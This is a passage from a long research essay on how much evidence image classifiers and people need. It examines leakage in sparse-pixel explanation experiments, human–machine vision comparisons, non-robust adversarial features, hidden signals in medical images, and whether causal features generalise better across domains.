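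In an extreme case, a selector could classify the full CIFAR-10 image and then keep only one pixel from the top row, the first pixel for class 1, the second for class 2, and so on for all ten classes. A second network trained on the resulting images would learn to infer the class from the pixel's position. It would be right as often as the selector, even if every surviving pixel were the same shade of grey. The pixel contains no evidence about the object, and a person could not identify the object from it. Real remnants have far more room for such a code. There are about 2²⁹⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so the choice can carry up to about 290 bits, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3.

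Machine-learning systems do learn this trick. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together. When one such method, L2X, kept a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, the predictor still named the digit correctly 96% of the time. The paper also proves that if the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best strategy under a penalty on the number of pixels never needs more than one.

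L2X trains its two halves to cooperate. Carter's selecting networks had no such training, but the positions of selected pixels can reveal the label even without it. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) took common methods for ranking pixels by importance, turned each ranking of a CIFAR-10 image into a black-and-white mask, and discarded the image. A network trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy in the best case, compared with 85% on full images.

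They explain the leak with *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reveals about b. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how well any network can do on masked images. The first term on the right is what the visible pixel values reveal once the mask is known, which is the quantity researchers want. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third corrects for overlap and is zero if the mask can be read off the masked image, because the mask then adds nothing new. Filling every hidden pixel with one fixed value, as Carter and colleagues did with zeros, makes the mask easy to read, so the second term counts in full.

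The 80% comes from other ranking methods, so it doesn't measure the leak in Carter's remnants. Their own appendix gives a better indication. They trained each of three network designs on the remnants chosen by each of the three, and these were the accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Pixels chosen by | ResNet20 trained on them | ResNet18 trained on them | VGG16 trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
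| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Nobody (full images) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 is more accurate when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 picks than when trained on full images. This is hard to explain unless the selected pixels carry some information about ResNet18's prediction. Carter and colleagues instead take the same results as proof that the pixel patterns are valid signals regardless of architecture.

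The selection can also leak the verdict without encoding it in the positions of the selected pixels. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that choosing features because they support a class can make that class look more probable than the full input warrants, since the choice leaves out whatever counts against it. In the paper's example, a hospital discharge note that includes "denies chest pain" might imply a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted, but without "denies" the estimate might rise to 80%. The equivalent in the cow example would be keeping the grass and masking the hump. This kind of selection is probably why Carter's networks were more confident on the remnants than on the full images.

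There are several remedies for the leak through position. Rong and colleagues fill each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They scored eight methods of ranking pixels in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a fixed filler, the two scorings ranked the methods in unrelated orders (a rank correlation of −0.01), but with the new filler the correlation rose to 0.61. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues instead train the judging network on randomly masked images, so that it cannot learn a code, and only then show it the chosen pixels. This does not solve the problem of omitted counter-evidence. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses only masks that are independent of the image's content, which rules out a leak altogether.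 *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a test with Rong's filler because the standard tests can leak.

By that strict standard, the leak-free result for CIFAR-10 is the 50.3% from random pixels. The chosen pixels may well be more informative than random ones, but Carter's experiments can't separate that advantage from the leak.

### Masked images are unlike real ones

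This objection doesn't apply to one of Carter's findings. The original ResNet20 was trained on full images, so it couldn't have learned a code, and it still scored 92.5% on the remaining pixels. But the search had kept the pixels that preserved this network's answer, so the agreement is close to guaranteed. The finding shows that such subsets exist, but not that the network depends on them when given the whole image.

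A thumbnail with 95% of its pixels missing is also very different from anything in the training data, and a network's response to it can be erratic. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier that became more likely to predict "healthy" as unimportant regions were removed, even though the tumour was still visible. Masking hid that classifier's dependence on good evidence, whereas in Carter's case it may have made a classifier appear to depend on bad evidence.

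In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that the network ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" on a blank background, the same label it gave the full photograph. When they restored a few more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "newt". The first set was sufficient on a blank background, which is a much weaker property than screening off the rest of the picture, in the sense used earlier for the last digit of a number. If it had screened off the rest, adding pixels from the photograph could not have changed the label.

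Their sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image over three networks and three data sets, but a set counted as sufficient if the network still ranked the original label first, even with very little confidence. One washbasin kept its label at a confidence of 0.04, down from 0.6 in the full photograph. When Kelly and Chockler looked for sets that reproduced the original confidence exactly, and whose removal changed the answer, the average rose to about 53%. Both figures describe how much of an image a network "needs", but under different criteria.

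Small patches offer a cleaner test. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes on thumbnails like those in CIFAR-10. Each network cuts an image into overlapping squares, enlarges them to a standard size, scores each one without using its position, and classifies the image by the best score. The patches therefore match the training data, and their position can't hint at the class. For 3,492 of 5,000 test images, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next smaller one, a sharp drop like one an earlier study found in people.

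The patch networks also did poorly on similar classes. A wheel suggests a car or a truck but doesn't show which, so the networks tended to predict one class and rarely the other. The researchers had to build a new set of classes with fewer such pairs. Someone who knew only that a wheel was enough for a network to predict "car" could not tell whether it had learned about cars or had just never had to distinguish them from trucks.

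### Subset size as a warning sign

If a small subset indicates a fragile decision, subset size should help predict mistakes. Carter and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, where correctly classified images had larger subsets than misclassified ones at every threshold they tried. Confidence doesn't explain the result, because the networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, which would normally make those subsets larger.

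Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found the opposite in newer networks. Their paper, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 ImageNet models, some with over a billion parameters, on 1,000 images. Their tool masks blocks of the image in many combinations, ranks pixels by their influence on the answer, and restores them in that order until the original label returns. After allowing for differences between models, they found that misclassified images needed more pixels than correctly classified ones, by 2.6% of the image area. The two studies may conflict because they used different stopping rules. When a model is wrong, another label often scores almost as high, and it could take more pixels to keep the wrong label on top than to push its confidence past a fixed threshold.

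The confidence threshold is unreliable if a network is overconfident. When Carter and colleagues recalibrated VGG16, its average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, and the number of test images on which it was at least 99% confident fell from 9,048 to 23.

They also tried two ways of making subsets larger. The first was an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several networks. A subset that one network classifies confidently is rarely enough for another, so an ensemble needs more pixels to classify an image confidently. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks scored 96.1% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for a single network. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other damage, the ensemble scored 77.0% and the single network 75.1%.

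The second was *input dropout*, which sets a random 20% of pixels to zero in both training and testing. It also enlarged the subsets. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on clean images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on damaged ones. The other two designs gained five to six points on damaged images. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts spurious signals. A more mundane explanation is that a network used to missing pixels copes better with noise. A relevant test in the appendix uses CIFAR-10.1, a set of undamaged new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. Dropout lowered accuracy on these by two to five points for all three designs, so its benefit did not extend to ordinary new images.

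On damaged images, ResNet20 did no worse with 5% of the pixels than with the full image, scoring 70.6% on the subsets and 69.4% on the full versions. This comparison therefore gives no sign that the subsets are brittle. It doesn't prove they are robust either, because the network selected the pixels after processing each full damaged image, so the subsets could still encode its prediction for that image, as before.

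A model can need less of an image and still be more accurate. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, EVA-Giant, a model with a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image and was right on 89% of the labelled images, while Inception networks needed about 24% and were right on 80% to 84%. Kelly and colleagues worry that such small subsets may indicate overfitting, but they note that a model can only have a small subset if it copes well with heavily masked images. A model that handles blank areas badly will need more of the image to keep its answer, whether or not it uses better evidence.

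## How much evidence people need, and whether that is a fair standard

Four people who saw only the pixels that a network had ranked highest named 19.2% of the images correctly. Carter and colleagues took this as a sign that the pixels meant nothing, which assumes that a model shouldn't be able to answer from evidence that isn't enough for a person. Psychologists can at least measure human-likeness, one of Bell and Wang's four frames, but the results depend heavily on who chose the fragments and how long people had to look.

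### Minimal images and the recognition gap

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They started with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and worked downwards:

1. Show a patch of the picture to a group of people and ask what the object is.
2. If at least half of them recognise it, make five reduced versions, by cropping the patch or lowering its resolution, and show those to new people.
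3. Stop at a patch that people recognise when none of its five reduced versions reaches 50%. That patch is a *minimal image*.

Ullman and colleagues tested 3,553 image patches on about 14,000 people online. Each person saw only one patch from each picture, so nobody could recognise a small patch from having seen a larger one. Participants could look at each patch for as long as they liked.

Recognition usually fell sharply in a single step. People could identify an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but not from anything smaller. The *recognition gap* measures this drop, so if 90% of people recognise the minimal image and 20% recognise the next version down, the gap is 0.7. In the comparison with machines, the gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the algorithms, which included a model of the primate visual system, three older computer-vision methods and a deep network.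 Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked and "that are critical for recognition".

But the search that produced the patches stopped where people began to fail, so some drop at that point was guaranteed only for people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the search with a network in place of the people. The network, BagNet-33, classifies an image by scoring squares of 33 × 33 pixels. At each step they kept the best-scoring crop, until every smaller version fell below a confidence of 0.5. On Ullman's own pictures, the network's gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, its confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

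This doesn't make the network more sensitive than people, because the two gaps measure different things. The human gap is a difference in the share of people who recognise each fragment, and people vary, while the network's gap is a difference in one model's confidence, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0 if the model is overconfident. But the result removes the contrast on which Ullman and colleagues had based their conclusion. Both people and networks can recognise small fragments and fail abruptly when the fragments shrink, though they need different fragments.

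In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) considers the remaining difference fairly minor, much as a child who prefers stickers and an adult who prefers money may still learn from rewards in the same way. That is reasonable if you want to know whether human and machine vision work alike. But it is less reassuring if you're checking whether a model is taking a shortcut, because a network that relies on the sky to recognize a plane and a person who relies on the cockpit could have equally large gaps.

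The 19.2% score has the same flaw as the 0.14, in reverse, because a network chose the pixels and people were tested on them. Funke and colleagues note that, by Ullman's reasoning, people's poor performance on machine-selected fragments would show that people lack something critical for recognition, a conclusion they call "obviously overreaching".

### A task that seemed to need the whole figure

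People can also be wrong about how much evidence a task requires. Funke and colleagues tested whether people and a neural network could tell closed outlines from open ones. Each outline was made of three to nine straight segments and appeared among distracting lines. Psychologists believe that people solve this kind of problem by *contour integration*, which joins distant pieces of a line into a whole. People got 88.4% right, while ResNet-50, a standard network that the researchers had trained further on these drawings, got 99.95%.

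The network's success doesn't show that it also learned to follow the line all the way round, because BagNet-33, which processes the drawing in squares that each cover less than 2% of it, was right close to 90% of the time. It found open outlines by detecting a short segment with a loose end. Every segment of the distractors was longer than that, so a short one with a loose end could only belong to the outline. The loose end is legitimate evidence because it makes an outline open, but the segment's length was informative only because of how the researchers drew the distractors. When they added distractors with shorter segments, BagNet failed.

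ResNet-50 did well on those drawings, so it can't have depended much on the same cue. But it showed other weaknesses when Funke and colleagues tested it on 15 variants of the task without retraining. It coped with extra edges, missing distractors and curved outlines below a certain size. Larger outlines lowered its accuracy somewhat, and changes to the width or colour of the lines reduced it almost to chance. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The researchers expected people to manage the other variants too, which seems likely, but they didn't test this.

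"People need to see the whole figure" can therefore mean that people solve the task by seeing the whole figure, or that it cannot be solved any other way. The BagNet result refutes the second for this set of drawings but is not evidence against the first.

Vision-language models do seem unable to combine the local cues in some pictures into a whole. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests this ability. On one set of 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, while GPT-5.5, GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus scored between 18.3% and 30.0%. Results varied widely by type of item. The best model beat the human average on one type, 88% to 71%, but people scored higher on another, 89% to 18%. The human averages are rough because only seven people took part in total.

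*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how three models performed on 51 tests that psychologists use on patients. The models were excellent at recognising ordinary objects, but their deficits in simpler visual abilities would be clinically significant in a person. A model can evidently name objects well without the simpler skills that people seem to rely on to do so.

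### Comparing like with like

Firestone argues that researchers should study machines the way psychologists study infants and chimpanzees, by separating competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does in a particular test). Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at objects that float unsupported. So they know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Firestone draws three rules from experiments on vision.

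The first rule is to give machines human limits. Many *adversarial examples*, images altered to make a network misclassify them, look unchanged to people, and some of the alterations are too small to change a single pixel on an ordinary display. When Elsayed and colleagues added a simulated retina to the front of the networks they were attacking, the alterations that still worked also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. An altered picture of a cat that the networks classified as a dog had features that looked doglike to people.

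Researchers should also test people under the same limits as the machine. A network that classifies a pattern of noise as a crossword puzzle has to pick one of its labels and can't answer "some grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of labels for such images, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The third rule is to fit the task to each system, as Funke and colleagues did with the minimal images.

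A difference that survives these checks may be deep, but even a careful comparison can end up describing only the networks that were tested. Firestone's example of such a difference was judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues had found that nine networks performed at or near chance on this, although they could tell whether one shape was inside another. Funke and colleagues then got high accuracy from ResNet-50 on all 23 problems in the same test, with 28,000 training images instead of the earlier study's million. The earlier networks had at most six layers.

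In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) warns against *anthropofabulation*, the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Animal researchers have made this mistake, for instance by testing children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then treating the scores as comparable.

Buckner also describes experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people choose between options and the experimenter then hands them one they rejected. Most readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. So asking a radiologist which part of an X-ray mattered won't reliably reveal what evidence the radiologist used. Experiments that withhold evidence from people are a better guide, but the experimenter has to choose the viewing conditions.

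### Four viewing conditions, four human scores

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much those conditions matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks for vision-language models, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand. In all, 153 people completed 35,136 trials. These are the accuracies for the 100 people who took the main test online:

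| Condition | Time with the image | Question first appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 34% of the questions after a glimpse and 62% with guided search. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had time to look and 1.8 when they didn't.

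Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 did better than people who had a glimpse, but only six did better than people using guided search. Seven models are therefore above or below "human level" depending on how the people were tested, which papers seldom report. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

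Even guided search doesn't measure the best that people can do. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people using guided search got 60.6% on the sample in HumanVQA. They saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in. V* and two other benchmarks supplied only 30% of the questions, but 76% of those that people missed and the stronger models got right. In many of those cases, people may have been unable to see the evidence.

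Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard for comparing people with models, because a model usually receives the question and the image together. That makes sense for comparing accuracy, but it doesn't settle how much evidence people need, since a glimpse is often enough and sometimes even a long look isn't. Ullman's minimal images have the same problem. People had unlimited time to study them, and a follow-up that Ullman and colleagues list found that recognition at this level can take seconds to develop. If people had seen each patch for only 80 milliseconds, the minimal images would presumably have been larger.

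Accuracy is also a poor guide to which evidence a system uses, so Kang and colleagues compared which questions people and models got wrong. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5%, well above people in every condition, but its mistakes overlapped most with those of people using guided search, though only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best matches between a model and a human condition reached about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest under guided search. As the researchers point out, missing the same questions is also a weaker similarity than using the same evidence.

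### Why people might be the right reference

The most direct argument for a human standard is that people assigned the labels. A picture is labelled "cow" because somebody judged that it shows one. If the intended task is to reproduce that judgement, evidence that would never affect it can only be a stand-in for evidence that would. The argument is weaker when the label records a fact that doesn't depend on human judgement, such as whether a patient who had a mammogram later developed cancer.

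Another argument concerns which patterns are likely to continue. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet we expect emeralds examined later to be green. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped which similarities we notice, so the ones that seem natural to us are ones that served our ancestors well.

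This gives some reason to trust human cues over a pattern that only a network detects, at least for cows. Our ancestors never had to read X-rays or predict how proteins fold, and Buckner sees little reason to think evolution prepared us for such problems.

The practical argument for holding models to a human standard is that it lets people oversee them. If a model recognises cows by their horns, anyone can foresee trouble with hornless breeds, collect pictures of them and check. People can also look at a single picture and see whether the horns are there. They can't do either for a cue they can't perceive, even if the cue is excellent.

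People also rely on sparse evidence. Radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms at better than chance after half a second. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference in radiologists' performance between such glimpses and unlimited viewing, though the signal was weak in both cases. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms of women who later developed cancer, and found that radiologists can sense the disease before any overt sign appears.

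Some of those earlier images contained no visible sign of cancer, so nobody could have pointed to a lesion in them. The radiologists may be responding to the texture of the breast as a whole. According to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, this first impression adds information to what people or machines get from detailed inspection. A standard that allowed only evidence people can point to would exclude some of the evidence experts use.

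Quick impressions also mislead people. *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations* examines the five images that people recognised least often and suggests that people confused some of the targets with nearby objects. A standard object detector got all five right. Five images are too few to show how common such errors are, but they suggest that context can cause mistakes in people as well as machines.

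### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) is the strongest challenge to the human standard. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial alterations work because they change features that really do predict the label. Researchers had tended to regard adversarial examples as a sign that networks pick up noise.

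Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over the data. The feature is *robustly* useful if some of the correlation remains after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each image:

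E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

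1. Take an image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until a standard network classifies the image as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations were only noise, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

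In a harder version, every dog got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet. This version matters because a slight trace of the new label can leak into the visible features when labels are random. With a fixed rule, anything the network learns from the visible dog lowers its test score.

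The experiment also avoids the weakness in Carter's sparse-pixel test, where the choice of pixels could encode the answer. The experiment uses unaltered test photographs, so a code hidden in the training images would help only if ordinary photographs also contained it, in which case it would be a real feature of the data.

However, those photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the test shows only that the invisible features predict labels within that collection, which a shortcut would also do. The features might not work with a different camera or in a different country, and by definition they fail when somebody tampers with the image. Whether relying on them is a shortcut depends on whether the intended task includes tampering. A program that sorts family photographs might not have to handle it, but a car that reads road signs does, since people have made stickers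 that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that the second kind exists.

Buckner adds a category between signal and noise, the *artifact*, which can be useful for prediction even though the method of observation produced it. You can work out where the sun was from a lens flare in a photograph, but there was no flare in the scene. A feature isn't an artifact just because people can't see it, though. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

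Buckner suggests triangulation as one way to tell them apart, which means applying several methods to the same data and trusting what they all find. The sparse pixel sets do poorly on this test, since one network usually can't classify the sets that another has chosen. Ilyas's features do better. Five other network designs could learn from alterations made with a ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. But these are all neural networks trained in similar ways, so they could share an artifact. Buckner concedes that until researchers know which design choices produce which features, they won't know what to vary.

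### Signals that doctors miss

In some medical cases, cues that people cannot see can be checked against a fact. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes several. Networks can predict blood pressure, smoking and major cardiac events from photographs of the retina, and they can use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients report. The knee model offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Restricting it to the evidence doctors already used would have ruled out that improvement.

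*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a more fragile signal. Clinicians know of no distinct difference between the retinas of men and women, but a model trained on 84,743 photographs identified sex correctly 86.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye clinic elsewhere. In that set, the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease affecting the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. The researchers could find this weakness without knowing what cue the model was using, because they tested diseased eyes separately.

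The most troubling case is predicting race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it, and removing any single ninth made little difference. They also did better than chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels.

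Unlike the metal token, this signal isn't tied to one hospital's habits. It is sparse, abundant and stable, so neither a test of how little the model needs nor a test at a new hospital would flag it. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a network trained to detect disease could also pick up race and make different errors for different groups, while the radiologist checking its work would see nothing unusual in the image. They say that predicting race is not the problem in itself. To catch the unequal errors, a hospital would have to record patients' race and compare the model's error rates between groups.

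## Whether a cue must be a cause

Human perception is an unreliable test of whether a cue is legitimate, so some researchers ask instead whether the cue is a cause. Whatever causes a disease at one hospital presumably causes it at the next, whereas a metal token may mean something different there. Few papers on shortcuts make this argument, but there is a well-developed causal theory of when a cue will keep working, and researchers have tested it on real data.

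### Causes, symptoms and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) draw a simplified one for skin cancer. Arrows run from two causes, one of them sun exposure, to the disease, and from the disease to two symptoms.

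An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x without changing any other mechanism. For example, P(cancer | dark spot) is the share of people with a dark spot on their skin who have cancer. P(cancer | do(dark spot)) is the share of people who would have cancer if somebody painted a dark spot on everyone. That share is the usual cancer rate, because dark spots don't cause cancer. Giving everyone more sun would raise the rate, because sun exposure is a cause of skin cancer.

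Symptoms are often the better evidence, though. Kostin and colleagues turn the graph into equations, treating the disease as a number Y:

X₁ = U₁ + μ₁ and X₂ = U₂ + μ₂ (the causes)

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U (the disease)

X₃ = Y + U₃ + μ₃ and X₄ = Y + U₄ + μ₄ (the symptoms)

Each U is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and each μ is a constant that can differ between populations. If you know both causes, the best prediction of Y is X₁ + X₂, and the average squared error is 1, the variance of the remaining noise. If you know only the symptom X₄, the error is 0.75, so this one effect of the disease predicts it better than both of its causes together.

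### Invariant predictors

Suppose we train a predictor on one population, the source P, and use it on another, the target Q. A set of features S is *invariant* between them if

P(Y | X_S) = Q(Y | X_S)

People with the same values of those features have the same chance of each outcome in both places. A predictor built on such features is called an *invariant predictor*.

In the skin-cancer example, the target population has different skin tones, which changes how the symptom X₃ looks. Kostin and colleagues also make both causes more common there. In their equations, μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ all rise by t, while X₄ depends on the disease as before. The first three rows below are their results, and the last row follows from the same equations.

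| Features used | Error in the source population | Error in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X₄ alone | 3/4 | 3/4 + t²/4 |

The two causes are invariant because the process that turns them into disease has not changed. Adding the symptom, X₄, keeps the set invariant and halves the error, so a feature doesn't have to be a cause to belong in an invariant predictor. But X₄ isn't invariant by itself, because the disease has become more severe on average in the target population and a predictor that uses only the symptom cannot adjust for that. This is the same mistake as combining the right likelihood ratio with the wrong prior odds.

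Using all four features is still best when the shift is small, so a cue that drifts a little can be worth using. All four features beat the causes plus X₄ until t reaches about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, and the causes alone until about 2.4.

Causes are the usual candidates for cues because they are safest when you don't know what will shift. If any symptom might change by any amount, every predictor that relies on symptoms can go badly wrong, and only the predictor that uses both causes has a guaranteed limit on its error. This guarantee holds only if the data include all the direct causes and those causes produce the disease in the same way everywhere.

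Invariant features are also hard to identify. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of source data can show whether a set of features is invariant between source and target. With several source populations, researchers can at least check which sets are invariant among those. A method from 2016, *invariant causal prediction*, keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes this check. Suppose that the source populations differ only in sun exposure, X₁. All eight sets that contain X₁ pass, and X₁ is the only feature they share. A predictor that uses X₁ alone does not account for the change in the other cause, and its error in the target population grows without limit as t increases.

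### Sixteen tasks where more features won

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the theory on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of facts such as age, schooling and habits. The cases in each task were divided into several groups, called *domains*, so that the researchers could train a model on some domains and test it on a new one.

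They used published research to sort each task's features by causal role. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups, and the clear causes included education, former smoking and sex. Obesity and diet counted only as "arguably causal", because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. High blood pressure and heart disease were effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks and found no task in which using only causal features gave better predictions in a new domain. Models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, allowing for sampling error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than the models with all the features. They lost less only on hospital mortality, because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

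The comparison is lopsided because Nastl and Hardt were strict about what counted as a cause. In the two intensive-care tasks, they accepted only 5 of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal features, of which there are 1,445 in the intensive-care tasks, are a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models that used these features lost about as much accuracy in new domains as models that used every feature. The experiments therefore show that discarding the other features lost information without improving stability, not that causes are bad evidence.

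Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and their results resemble the skin-cancer example. Predictions from these features alone were no more accurate than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they were extremely inaccurate in new domains. But adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The few exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set there left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is surely a cause of whether the student gets it right. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this.

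*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result for intensive-care patients. Its model was trained on patients aged 75 or under and predicted outcomes for older ones. A version that used only direct causes was accurate, but a version fine-tuned on all the variables did better. The second version was built on the causal one, so the result supports adding other features to the causes, not ignoring the causes.

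Some training methods search for invariant features instead of relying on experts to name the causes. On the eight tasks with enough data to try them, these methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that most such methods also fail to beat ordinary training consistently on standard benchmarks. They argue that the conditions that would guarantee success cannot be verified with only a few training domains. A method that tries to meet those conditions may also discard information that any good predictor needs.

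### Why the causal predictors lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt called causal were often unstable. For the three tasks where causal models had fallen furthest behind, they examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were in causal or arguably causal features. In the income task, for example, the relation of place of birth and race to income changed a lot. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal features, so it is no surprise that using them helped the models.

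Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified those features or missed some hidden factor. To show that causal predictors can win, they generated data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the predictor with all the features won. When s became −1, which reverses the meaning of every feature in r, the predictor that used only x won.

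This demonstration shows that stable features predict better than unstable ones, which nobody disputes. It shows less about causes than it seems to, because x and r both appear in the formula that produces y, and nothing in the mathematics makes x a cause and r something else. If the sign of a had flipped instead, the "causal" predictor would have failed.

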